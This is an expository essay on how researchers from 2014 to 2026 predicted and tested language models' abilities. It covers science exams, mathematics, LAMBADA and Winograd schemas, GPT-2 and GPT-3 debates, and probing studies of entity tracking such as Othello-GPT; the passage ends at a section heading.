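In 2014 the Allen Institute for AI launched Aristo, a system for answering school science questions. At first it correctly answered fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions for nine- and ten-year-olds. In 2016 the best AI system scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade science exam, for pupils of about 14. Clark and colleagues reported that by 2019 Aristo scored 91.6% on New York State's exam for the same grade.

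The 2019 figure covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up roughly a quarter of the New York exam. One question is what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. The right answer, that they move more rapidly, requires knowing that melting involves heat and that heat makes particles move faster.

Aristo combined eight programs, or solvers. The older ones searched a collection of texts for a sentence that stated the answer, measured how often words in the question and answer occurred together, or tried to connect simple facts into a chain. The newest two used BERT and RoBERTa, networks that learn by predicting hidden words in a text, which makes them similar to models that predict the next token. For each possible answer, each of these two solvers gave its network the question, the answer and some relevant sentences from its texts, then chose the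 answer that the network scored highest.

Most of the system's performance came from these two solvers. They had learned from large amounts of general text, then from English reading tests, and only then from science questions, rather than from experiments or formal rules, so most of the progress in science at this level was progress in language.

Clark and colleagues checked whether the scores were misleading. The wording of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question can sometimes reveal the right one, but a version of the network given only the answers scored about 38%, compared with 25% for guessing. Aristo averaged 93.3% on eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which hadn't existed when the project began. When the researchers added four more wrong answers to each question, chosen to fool the system, its score fell by about 10%.

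Of the 30 errors that the researchers examined, 17 came from questions for which Aristo had found no useful sentence. Another eight came from questions that required understanding the situation they described. In one, a student gives several fungus cultures the same light and the same growing medium but different amounts of garlic. Asked which variable the student is controlling, Aristo wrongly chose the amount of growth. The answer could not be found in a textbook because the experiment was made up for the question.

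Aristo also did badly on a test of simple counting. In one example, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and gets some milk, and the question is how many objects he is holding. Aristo scored 6% on such questions, worse than guessing, largely because it often answered "three". To answer correctly, it would have had to keep track of what Daniel was carrying after each sentence. But Clark and colleagues found that the network could do their tests almost perfectly after training on them, so the low score shows only that such networks hadn't learned to keep track from reading-comprehension tests and science exams, not that they couldn't.

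### An E in mathematics

In the same year, neural networks were still poor at school mathematics. In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) generated two million training questions for each of many question types, based on the British curriculum up to age 16 plus some harder topics. They gave the network each question as a string of characters and counted its answer as right only if every character matched the correct answer.

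The researchers chose not to connect the network to a computer algebra system, which would have done most of the calculations without error, because they wanted to know what a general-purpose network could learn for itself. Their best one was a transformer with 30 million parameters. GPT-3, also a transformer, would have almost 6,000 times as many. The researchers' network got 76% of new questions right when they resembled those in training, but only 50% when they involved larger numbers, longer lists or other extra difficulty.

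The network got at least 90% right on questions that only added and subtracted several numbers, and on those that only multiplied and divided them. It got about 50% right when questions mixed all four operations and used brackets. Working out (3 + 4) × (10 − 2), for example, requires finding 7 and 8, remembering them and then multiplying them. Saxton and colleagues suspected that the network had never learned to carry out steps like these and relied instead on "relatively shallow tricks".

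Some of its mistakes would be bizarre coming from a pupil. It could add seven large, varied numbers, but gave 6 as the sum of seven ones. One version correctly answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but gave 69 when the full stop was missing.

Saxton and colleagues also tested the network on 40 questions from real exams for 16-year-olds, leaving out any with graphs or tables. It got 14 right, equivalent to a grade E. The score reflects reading as well as mathematics, since the network had trained on questions with very little variety in their wording and the exam questions were written in an examiner's English.

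Three years earlier, the Todai program had solved four problems out of six from a paper for University of Tokyo applicants. Its researchers had built the mathematics into the program, and its weakness was reading. Saxton and colleagues made their network learn everything from examples, and it couldn't calculate reliably. So by 2019 hand-built systems were better at mathematics than at language, while the reverse was true of systems that learned from data. People at the time could have predicted that either ability would come first, depending on which approach they expected to win.

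### The olympiad as a grand challenge

Few people in 2019 claimed to know how a machine might do difficult mathematics. That September, Leonardo de Moura, who had created the formal proof language Lean, announced a contest to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) (de Moura, 2019, *IMO Grand Challenge*). Asked whether there was a prize, he joked about glory, AI legend status and seven-digit salaries.

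Under the rules proposed on the IMO Grand Challenge site, the AI would receive each problem in Lean and have to return a Lean proof that the kernel could check within ten minutes. It would have 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, the same as human contestants, and would get no partial credit. It could use unlimited computing power but not the internet. Its makers would have to release it as open source before the olympiad began.

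The organisers chose this format to avoid arguments about scoring. The contest would also test mathematics with almost no language, because the AI wouldn't have to read problems in English, which the Todai program had needed help to do.

The organisers set no date. Selsam (2019), one of those behind the challenge, wrote that it was not at all clear which existing approach to AI could win, if any, and that this was one reason to attempt it. In an exchange with Miranda the next month (Miranda and Selsam, 2019), he said the aims were fundamental progress in computer science and, eventually, a gold medal. He added that those involved disagreed about how large a part machine learning would play. In 2020 Quanta Magazine described the challenge as a moonshot, and de Moura told the magazine that if Lean entered that year's olympiad, "we'd probably get a zero."

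Four years later, two mathematicians marked an AI system's solutions to that summer's olympiad problems, and Google DeepMind announced the result in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*. The organisers of the challenge had been right that the goal was difficult and that no existing method could reach it, but no one could infer from this how long it would take.

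### Dated predictions and later memories

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought people were expecting too much too soon. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most took the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, so it can show that a forecaster was too pessimistic but not that they were too optimistic. Some of Brooks's entries also had a "by" date, so they could show either error.

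Brooks's list included a conversational agent that carries long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. Two years before GPT-3, he treated keeping track of a long conversation as a distinct and difficult problem. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so whether he was too pessimistic depends on how much context counts as long-term, which he didn't specify.

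GPT-3 did not change Brooks's mind. In his review of 2020, *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) wrote that AI had reached no big milestone that year and classed GPT-3 among the "overhyped stupidities". He also worried that his own predictions had been too optimistic. They remain useful because he published them in advance and did not change the original wording.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the earlier expectations differently at a conference in October 2023, saying that creativity had been easier for AI than people thought. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) reports that he recalled a general belief in 2014 that AI would do robotic and technical jobs well but would never be a great creative thinker.

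Altman seems to have remembered his own view accurately. At the same conference in 2014, he had said that a computer doctor would be better with numbers, but that no existing computer came close to handling cases that needed judgment, creativity or empathy. That was probably a fair description of computers at the time. He didn't say when it would change, so later progress can't show that he was wrong.

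Altman's claim about what everyone else believed is harder to accept. People who know how things turned out often misremember what they expected, and saying that everybody was surprised makes a better story. Altman also didn't say whom he had in mind. In 2016, the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a median of 11.4 years for a machine to compose a song good enough for the American Top 40. They might have been less hopeful in 2014, and they may not have considered a pop song great creative work. But they clearly expected machines to do some creative work eventually, and their answers have been on record since 2017.

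## 2016–2020: the argument that coherent text requires tracking context

An argument from information theory supports, up to a point, Brooks's view that keeping track of context is a difficult problem in its own right:

1. Some words in a text depend on facts that the text established much earlier.
2. A model that ignores those facts gives the right words lower probabilities than it could, which raises its loss.
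3. Training lowers the loss, so enough training forces the model to keep track of the facts.

The second step rests on a theorem about entropy, which is the average surprise of the best possible predictor, one that knows the true probability of every continuation. No model can have a lower average loss than this. If W is the next word, C is the recent text and D is everything before that, then

H(W | C, D) ≤ H(W | C)

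If a predictor already has context C, giving it more context D cannot raise the entropy of the next word on average, because the predictor can ignore D. The entropy stays the same only when D adds no information about the next word beyond what C provides.

The theorem holds on average, so a plot twist can still make a particular word harder to guess. It also describes the best possible predictor, whereas a real model may do worse with more context if it uses it badly.

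In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people predict English by having a person guess each letter of a passage until they got it right. He used the number of guesses to estimate the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, a range Gwern quotes. For someone who knew nothing about English, the figure would be about 4.75 bits, because the 26 letters and the space would all seem equally likely. People do better because they know spelling and grammar, but also because they know about the world and remember what they have read of the passage.

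### How much a forgotten fact costs

In a story, a woman locks her keys in the car on page one, and page three contains the sentence "She remembered that her keys were still in the car". A model that doesn't use the earlier event might give the final word a probability of 0.01, since keys can be in a bag, a drawer, a coat or a door. A model that does use it might give "car" a probability of 0.8, which would lower the word's surprisal from 6.64 bits to 0.32, a reduction of 6.3 bits on one word.

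Saving 6 bits is a lot for one word, but if only one word in 100 depends on a fact from much earlier in the text, the average saving is 0.06 bits per word. By Shannon's estimates, an average English word, with the space after it, carries between 3 and 7 bits, so perfect tracking of context would lower the loss by one or two percent.

Tracking context therefore lowers a model's loss, but only a little. Learning to spell lowers it far more, and while such easier gains remain, training will mostly teach the model those. Gwern gives rough figures for this progression. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and knowing that "e" is more common than "z" reduces it to about 5. Learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4 bits, and learning which words occur together reduces it to below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

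After that, progress is slow. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" with equal probability adds one bit of loss over about 70 characters, which is less than 0.02 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it barely changes the loss. If a character is alive and then dead ten sentences later without explanation, Gwern estimates that the error adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

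### Two forecasts from one premise

People who agreed that coherent text requires tracking context drew different conclusions from it. Some expected machines to write well only late, because they thought tracking takes memory and reasoning that machines lacked and that training hardly rewarded it. Others argued that a machine that writes well must have learned to follow people, objects and motives, so good machine text would be a sign of general ability.

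Gwern argued that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction". According to The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the *New Yorker* in 2019 that a machine with enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding.

Both forecasts could fail if readers accept text that only seems coherent, because the premise that coherent text requires tracking context applies only to text that really is coherent. Machines could produce the seemingly coherent kind early, and it would be little evidence of their other abilities. To find out which kind models were producing, researchers had to test whether they used distant context at all.

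### Guessing the last word

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues built a test of context tracking in *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016). They were worried about systems that produce sensible fragments without keeping track of what they have just produced. One chatbot of the time answered that it was a lawyer when asked what its job was, then that it was a doctor when asked straight afterwards what it did.

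The test is to supply the last word of a passage from an unpublished novel. In one passage, a man tries to smile without dropping his cigarette, and Julia tells him that she has already focused and he only has to click the shutter. In the last sentence, he nods, throws the cigarette away and takes the ____. Anyone who has read the whole passage can supply "camera", although the word hasn't appeared in it, but nobody could get it from the last sentence alone.

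Paperno and colleagues tested every passage on people to make sure that guessing its final word required the wider context. Two people in turn had to guess the word from the full passage. Then up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each, and if any of them got it, the researchers threw the passage out. About one in 25 passages survived. The final set has 10,022 passages, averaging about 75 tokens each.

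None of the five language models tested got more than 0.1% right. Choosing a capitalised word from the passage at random scored 7.3%, because the answer is often a character's name. The same models were competent at ordinary prediction, and the best of them got 21.9% right on unselected passages from the same novels.

The near-zero scores make the models look worse than they were. Before showing any passage to people, Paperno and colleagues used four simple language models to remove every passage whose last word any of them could easily predict. They acknowledged that standard models were therefore "bound to fail on it by design". The test did show that people could do something these models couldn't. The researchers suspected that success would require a longer-term memory and some ability to reason about its contents.

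### What older models did with distant words

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured how much preceding text a good model of that period used. They took a trained LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and stores what it retains in a fixed-size list of numbers. They altered the preceding text by cutting it short, shuffling it or replacing parts of it, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

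Removing all context before the last 150 tokens of newspaper text, or the last 250 of Wikipedia, raised the model's perplexity by only 1%. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. A 1% rise is about 0.014 bits per token, so the earlier text reduced the model's loss by only that much.

The LSTM made only crude use of much of the text it retained. Word order within a sentence mattered for only about the last 20 tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues could shuffle or even reverse all the words more than 50 tokens back without affecting the predictions. Replacing those words with random ones made the predictions worse, so the model was still using some information about which words had occurred. If a dog had bitten a man a hundred words earlier, the predictions would reflect that the text was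 about dogs, men and biting, but not who bit whom.

A weak pressure would produce this result, but the LSTM may instead have been unable to store more. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained LSTMs of different sizes. The bigger ones predicted better but didn't use context from further back, which seems to count against the idea that scale alone would solve the problem. However, all of these models were tiny by later standards, and the largest training text had about two million tokens.

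GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, which don't have to squeeze the past into a fixed-size summary. When predicting a token, a transformer can consult every earlier token in its window directly. GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens and GPT-3's 2,048, many times the length of a LAMBADA passage. Their scores on the test were very different from those of 2016:

| System | How the researchers put the question | Correct |
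|---|---|---|
| Best of five models, 2016 | Continue the passage | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Continue the passage | 52.7% |
| GPT-2, 2019 | The same, but with very common words such as "the" not allowed | 63.2% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Continue the passage | 76.2% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Fill in the blank, after several solved examples | 86.4% |

The rows for GPT-2 and GPT-3 come from OpenAI's own tests. Some of the improvement is unrelated to tracking context. Many of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could reasonably come next but couldn't end the sentence, and its score rose once OpenAI's researchers ruled most of these out. GPT-3 gained ten points when examples showed that the task was to fill a blank with one word. Brown and colleagues also found that many of the passages had been in GPT-3's training data, although its score on the others was within half a point of its overall score.

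Even so, such effects are far too small to explain the rise from almost nothing to more than three quarters. Within four years, models had learned to use the earlier part of a paragraph, although no one had designed a system for following stories. Anyone who had expected that ability to come late was wrong, at least for passages of 75 tokens, which are about a thousandth the length of a novel.

### The councilmen and the demonstrators

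Another test of whether a machine understood a text did not require long passages. It came from two sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis that differ by one verb. In both, the city councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit, either because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, without noticing the change.

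In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed using many such pairs as an alternative to Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the machine gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to say which of two things the pronoun refers to. Guessing scores 50%, and so does any rule that uses only the words the two sentences share, such as "choose the nearest noun", because it must be right for one sentence and wrong for the other.

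The rules also excluded pairs that a machine could solve by simple association. Levesque disallowed a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. In another disallowed pair, a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast or so slow. "Racing car" and "fast" occur together so often that a machine could answer without understanding the sentence.

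These schemas, like Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen, test knowledge of the world rather than the ability to remember a fact over many pages.

At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance on the test. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on a version of it than a system that always gave the most common answer. Scores rose quickly in 2019. Kocijan and colleagues list 72.5% in May and 90.1% in November on a standard set of 273 sentences. The systems that reached these scores were large networks trained first on ordinary text and then on problems of the same kind.

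Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had predicted this. In February 2011 he wrote to Ernest Davis, who was composing most of the Winograd schemas, that clever engineers would find ways to solve this narrow type of problem without coming close to solving the general one. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could solve it, and a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, built the first system to do much better than chance.

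Kocijan, Davis and their co-authors concluded that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense, let alone intelligence, a notable concession from people who had helped to create the challenge. They also found that nobody could say precisely which pairs a machine could solve by association. For example, a network trained on enough news will have learned to associate councils with fearing violence. On the other hand, it is easy to decide that a test never measured understanding once a machine has passed it. Machines' success on the schemas at least refuted the belief, widespread in the early years, that this sort of inference was far beyond statistical methods.

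### Babbling

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and publicly questioned whether it was too dangerous to release. The debate that followed was largely about whether the model's writing showed any understanding of its subject.

The economist Robin Hanson had given the sceptics a vocabulary two years earlier, in *Better Babblers* (2017). He described the ability to write as knowledge of correlations, such as which words are likely to come first, which word goes best with the previous one or the previous two, and so on, with similar correlations among sentences and chapters. With enough data, a machine can easily learn the low-order correlations, which involve only a few items at a time. Hanson thought real expertise consists of deep structures that produce very high-order correlations, which don't reduce to the simple ones.

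Hanson added that people mostly don't use the deep structures either. In eighteen years of marking essays, he had found that the median student learns which words go together and which combinations sound good. When the wording of an exam question suggested an incorrect answer, most students got it wrong. Hanson called talk that relies on low-order correlations "babbling", and thought it was enough for polite conversation and many inspirational lectures.

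The entropy argument is compatible with Hanson's view. A perfect predictor would have to learn the deep correlations in text, but a machine could pass for human long before it learned them, because its readers don't need them.

OpenAI's published samples from GPT-2 fit his description well. One reads like a press release about the discovery of unicorns. Scientists name the animals after their distinctive horn, but in the next sentence the animals have four horns. In another sample, an imitation of Tolkien, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Readers who skim can easily miss these errors, because they have to follow the story to notice that it is inconsistent. GPT-3's inconsistent article about the Methodists may have fooled people for the same reason.

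The blogger Scott Alexander was more impressed, and titled an essay *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*. The best reason for his view was the range of things GPT-2 could do without special training. If a user typed "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read") after an article, the model continued with a summary. The summaries were poor, but OpenAI had not set out to build a summariser, and learning only which words tend to appear near each other would not have led a model to return to the article's main points.

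In the same essay, Hanson expected machines to imitate low-quality student essays, so that schools would have to work harder to stop students from using them. This happened from late 2022. He also expected people to shift towards styles that machines couldn't copy, such as deeper talk, highly personal styles or insiders' irony, but that shift would be difficult to measure. The least convincing part of his account is the boundary between babble and depth, since he didn't specify how many words a correlation must span before it counts as deep. His kind of exam question, where the facts and the familiar phrases point to different answers, is more useful because it can be put to a machine.

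### Three trophies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of neural networks, collected such cases. In early 2020, he credited GPT-2 in The Gradient with sticking to a topic and its characters. It could also complete "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", though nobody had programmed a list of countries and languages into it.

GPT-2 was much worse at following events. When Marcus gave it a prompt in which two trophies were on a table and another was added, it gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed an earlier set of such examples as a quirk of numbers, which the model hadn't been specifically trained on. Marcus replied that GPT-2 did no better with animals, objects and places. It completed a prompt about someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos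 by saying that the person spoke fluent Creole. In another prompt, Marcus stated that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi is in Greece, and asked for the man's most likely language. GPT-2's answers on three tries were Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic.

The Delphi example is more informative than the Mykonos one. A model that gets Mykonos wrong may have had little training data about the island. In the Delphi prompt, Marcus put "Greece" a few words before the question, so GPT-2 had the fact it needed but used it only some of the time.

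Marcus also objected to Sutskever's claim in principle. He argued that understanding means interpreting, and that people often understand sentences they would never have predicted. Shakespeare's first audience may not have expected him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they knew what he meant. This doesn't quite answer Sutskever. Text has entropy, so even the best possible predictor will often give a low probability to what comes next. Predicting perfectly means giving each continuation the correct probability, and a predictor could give "a summer's day" a small but sensible probability and still understand it. Marcus made a stronger argument when he said that no real model was anywhere near that ideal, and that GPT-2 could score well on average while failing to count to three.

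He concluded from these failures that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Four months later, OpenAI released a model that used the same approach and was more than a hundred times as large.

Marcus and Davis (2020) tried again with GPT-3 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had refused them access, so another researcher, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their 157 tests in August. Marcus and Davis counted 71 of GPT-3's continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. In one failure, someone with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, the narrator goes to the garage for flour, finds a lost hat on top of it, puts on the hat and goes back to the kitchen, and the flour isn't mentioned again.

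Marcus and Davis chose tests that they expected to be difficult and tried them beforehand on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They discarded the tests that the game handled well and didn't count how many there were. The result therefore shouldn't be read as a success rate of 45%, and they called the totals "essentially meaningless". The tests show that GPT-3 sometimes lost track of a short scene, but not how often.

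Marcus and Davis also show how hard it is to grade such text. In one test, a mother is in Barcelona when her child is born, and the father is in Tokyo. GPT-3 correctly wrote that the child was born in Barcelona, which they recorded as a success, but it wrote in the next sentence that the child had never been to Barcelona.

### The last sliver of loss

The doubters included nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked on language processing and had been enthusiastic about GPT-2 but found the GPT-3 paper disappointing. In the blogger's view, GPT-2 had already shown what a much bigger transformer could do, and GPT-3 only showed it again at a larger scale. Most of the paper was about scores on standard benchmarks, which the blogger considered a poor guide to language ability.

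Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 an invented word, "farduddle", defined it as jumping up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence containing it. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles". The researchers treated this experiment as minor, but it seems much more interesting because the model must have taken the word's meaning from the prompt, the only place it existed. GPT-3 succeeded on all six words they tried, which is encouraging, but six is a very small sample.

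A commenter on the post argued that GPT-3 had confirmed the prediction that the same design would keep improving with size. nostalgebraist answered that the loss fell smoothly but performance on individual tasks did not follow it. On most of the reading-comprehension tests and several others, improvement had mostly flattened out by 175 billion parameters. The exceptions included translation, filling in missing words, and WinoGrande, a much larger collection of problems modelled on Winograd's. The last two are among the closest things in the paper to a test of using context, so the flattening elsewhere is weak evidence that context tracking had stopped improving.

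Writing in the months after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern recalled similar doubts. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or models might keep memorising facts without learning anything deeper, or they might need an entirely different design. Gwern had also expected returns to start diminishing before 100 billion parameters. The evidence from GPT-3 answered these doubts, because the model was well past that size and still improving at the expected rate. Gwern blamed bad prompts for some of its low scores and, extrapolating the graphs, guessed that models would solve WinoGrande by the time they had 10 trillion parameters.

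GPT-3 scored 77.7% on WinoGrande, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. People score about 94%. The scores moved in the direction Gwern expected, but the forecast can't be checked exactly because OpenAI never published the number of parameters in GPT-4.

A year after the first post, the same blogger, writing as nost (2021), argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* that the two sides disagreed about whether models would become noticeably more intelligent soon enough to matter. nost accepted that loss would keep falling as models grew, perhaps all the way to the entropy of text. nost also accepted that a model that got there would have most human abilities, since predicting a textbook or a debate between economists perfectly would require knowing what the writers and speakers know. But nost doubted that the gains would come soon enough, because the abilities people cared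 about might all depend on the last tiny reduction in loss.

The car keys arithmetic shows why this objection is serious. If an ability that saves 6.3 bits helps with only one word in 100,000, it lowers the loss by about 0.00006 bits per word, which is so little that a model might grow enormously before training produced the ability. The entropy argument implies that every such ability lowers the loss, but it doesn't predict when a model will learn any of them.

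nost also doubted that anyone knew what GPT-3 could do. A language model has learned to continue a text, including texts by people who make mistakes, and it isn't trying to show its abilities. A rat's behaviour in a maze is informative because there is food at the end. The equivalent for a model is to train it a little on the task, so that it has a reason to use whatever it has. On most tasks GPT-3, working from a prompt, had only about equalled BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received such training. Either GPT-3 was capable of far more than its scores suggested, or the extra size had bought very little. In a note added that November, nost conceded that researchers had since found a way to do the fairer test on smaller GPT models, which then did about as well as BERTs of similar size. The post gives no such result for GPT-3 itself.

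nost expected larger models to be highly impactful but banal. They would automate routine work with language but remain weak at abstract reasoning, and what reasoning they could do would achieve little. By the time of publication, nost no longer endorsed every claim in the draft. The forecast was badly wrong about language models, which by 2026 were solving open problems in mathematics. But developers had by then added reinforcement learning to next-token prediction, and nobody has shown that a larger GPT-3 would have solved such problems without it.

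## 2021–2026: how well language models track context when tested

The entropy argument is about what happens inside a language model, but until 2020 most of the evidence came from what models wrote. Output can mislead, because a model may produce the right word from a superficial association, or represent the relevant fact internally and still write something else. From 2021, researchers looked for the facts in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a text.

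One method is probing. For example, researchers can run a language model on thousands of short stories about a chest that ends up either empty or full, and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They then train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict from those numbers whether the chest is empty. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information. Researchers often prefer a linear probe, which only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, because it is too simple to compute the answer itself.

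A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers change the activations so that they indicate a full chest instead of an empty one, let the model continue, and check whether its output changes to match.

### Beakers and board games

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used both methods on BART and T5, two transformers trained on ordinary text. They trained the models further on texts from two artificial worlds. In one, each text lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. In the other, the player of a text adventure picks up keys and opens chests. The models only had to predict how the texts continued.

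A linear probe on T5 identified the final contents of 75.5% of the beakers, only modestly better than the 62.7% achieved by guessing that every beaker still held what it started with. The probe got all seven beakers right in 14.3% of cases, which that guess never did.

The researchers took two texts that began with the same beaker contents, then had one empty the first beaker and the other empty the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker from the text that emptied it into the other text. This should have made the model represent both beakers as empty, a situation neither text described. T5 then wrote instructions consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unaltered texts.

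In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) objected that most of the beaker questions were too easy. Many beakers never changed, and many others ended up empty, which a model can work out from an instruction to drain the beaker without using any earlier text. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases. In the rest, about an eighth of the total, the answer depended on both the starting contents and later instructions, and the probe was right in only 3.1%. The intervention also involved only beakers that a single instruction had emptied. The experiments therefore showed that the models used some information about the situation, but not that they could follow a series of changes.

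The board game Othello is a stricter test. Two players take turns placing discs, and each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's, which then changes colour. A written list of moves gives only the squares played, so a model probably could not predict legal moves without working out which colour disc is on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, never saw a board or the rules, but in new games its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02%.

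The best probe misread 1.7% of the squares, compared with at least 25.4% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well for positions that can't occur in a real game, so Othello-GPT was using its record of the board.

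That probe was nonlinear. Linear probes misread more than 20% of the squares, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board in a complicated form. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model recorded whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than its colour, and a linear probe could read this easily. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, since the model may store it in a form nobody has thought to look for.

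Othello-GPT supports the central step of the entropy argument, because training on prediction alone produced a record of the board. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because every move depends on the board, whereas perhaps one word in a hundred of a story depends on a fact from much earlier. Even a strong need to track the situation doesn't guarantee an accurate record. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) cites transformers trained on routes through a city, which made almost perfect predictions even though their internal maps made no spatial sense.

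### Seven boxes

To test tracking in English, Kim and Schuster described the contents of seven boxes and then up to twelve operations that each put an object into a box, took one out or moved one to another box. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Any object was equally likely to be in any box, so general knowledge didn't help.

GPT-3 showed no real ability to track how entities change over a text, despite its 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 did, and Kim and Schuster thought this was because OpenAI had trained it on computer code as well as ordinary text. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) found that code also helped openly available models. This fits the entropy argument. Programs are full of variables that change from line to line, so following changes probably improves a model's predictions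 much more often in code than in prose.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave a reworded version of the test to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and CodeLlama-13B, a smaller model trained heavily on code. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after seeing two solved examples, by the number of operations that affected the box it was asked about. An answer counted as correct only if it named every object in the box and no others.

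| Changes to the box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.3 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 16.1 | 12.3 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 6.9 |

The larger model's decline is about what we would expect if each change carried the same 9% risk of error, since 0.913⁷ is 0.53. The scores fall too unevenly to show that errors accumulate this way. If they did, a model reading a longer text would have less than a 1% chance of still being right after 60 changes.

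CodeLlama-13B did badly throughout, so training on code is not enough. The new wording may have made the test harder for it. The original text began with phrases like "Box 1 contains the apple", which a model could partly copy when completing "Box 1 contains". Tang and colleagues wrote "the apple is in Box 1" to prevent this. They also found that the model often failed to say that a box was empty.

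### Finding one object

Drożdż and Heilbron thought the box test was more like a logic puzzle than a story, and pointed out that nobody had compared models with people. They wrote short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, a woman puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, and moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. They compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations, only one of which had the character take the object from the right place.

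Guessing would score 50%. In Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size, the score rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. People who chose between two answers averaged 79.3%, about the same as the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. With more objects and places in the stories, people's accuracy fell from 89% to 76%, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with around 70 billion parameters each, stayed near 100%. People had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, so people with more time might do better.

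Replacing the key with an invented word such as "kel", or having the woman put happiness in a drawer, changed scores by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on where things usually are.

These results are compatible with the ones for GPT-3, which was over 400 times as large as the 410-million-parameter model, because the two tests require different things. To find the key, a model needs only the last sentence that describes it being moved, and in the example stories that sentence names the new place. To list what is in a box, a model has to combine every sentence that describes something being put in or taken out. Small models can evidently find the latest relevant fact, but even a model with 70 billion parameters often fails to combine several facts.

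Scores also depend on how researchers pose the question. Untuned Pythia models did no better than chance when asked a question directly, although their probabilities showed they could tell the right place from the wrong one. After training to follow instructions, OLMo 2, another family of open models, improved by up to 52 points on direct questions but didn't improve when the researchers compared probabilities. This supports nost's suspicion that the tests of 2020 missed some of what language models could do.

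### How a model finds the answer

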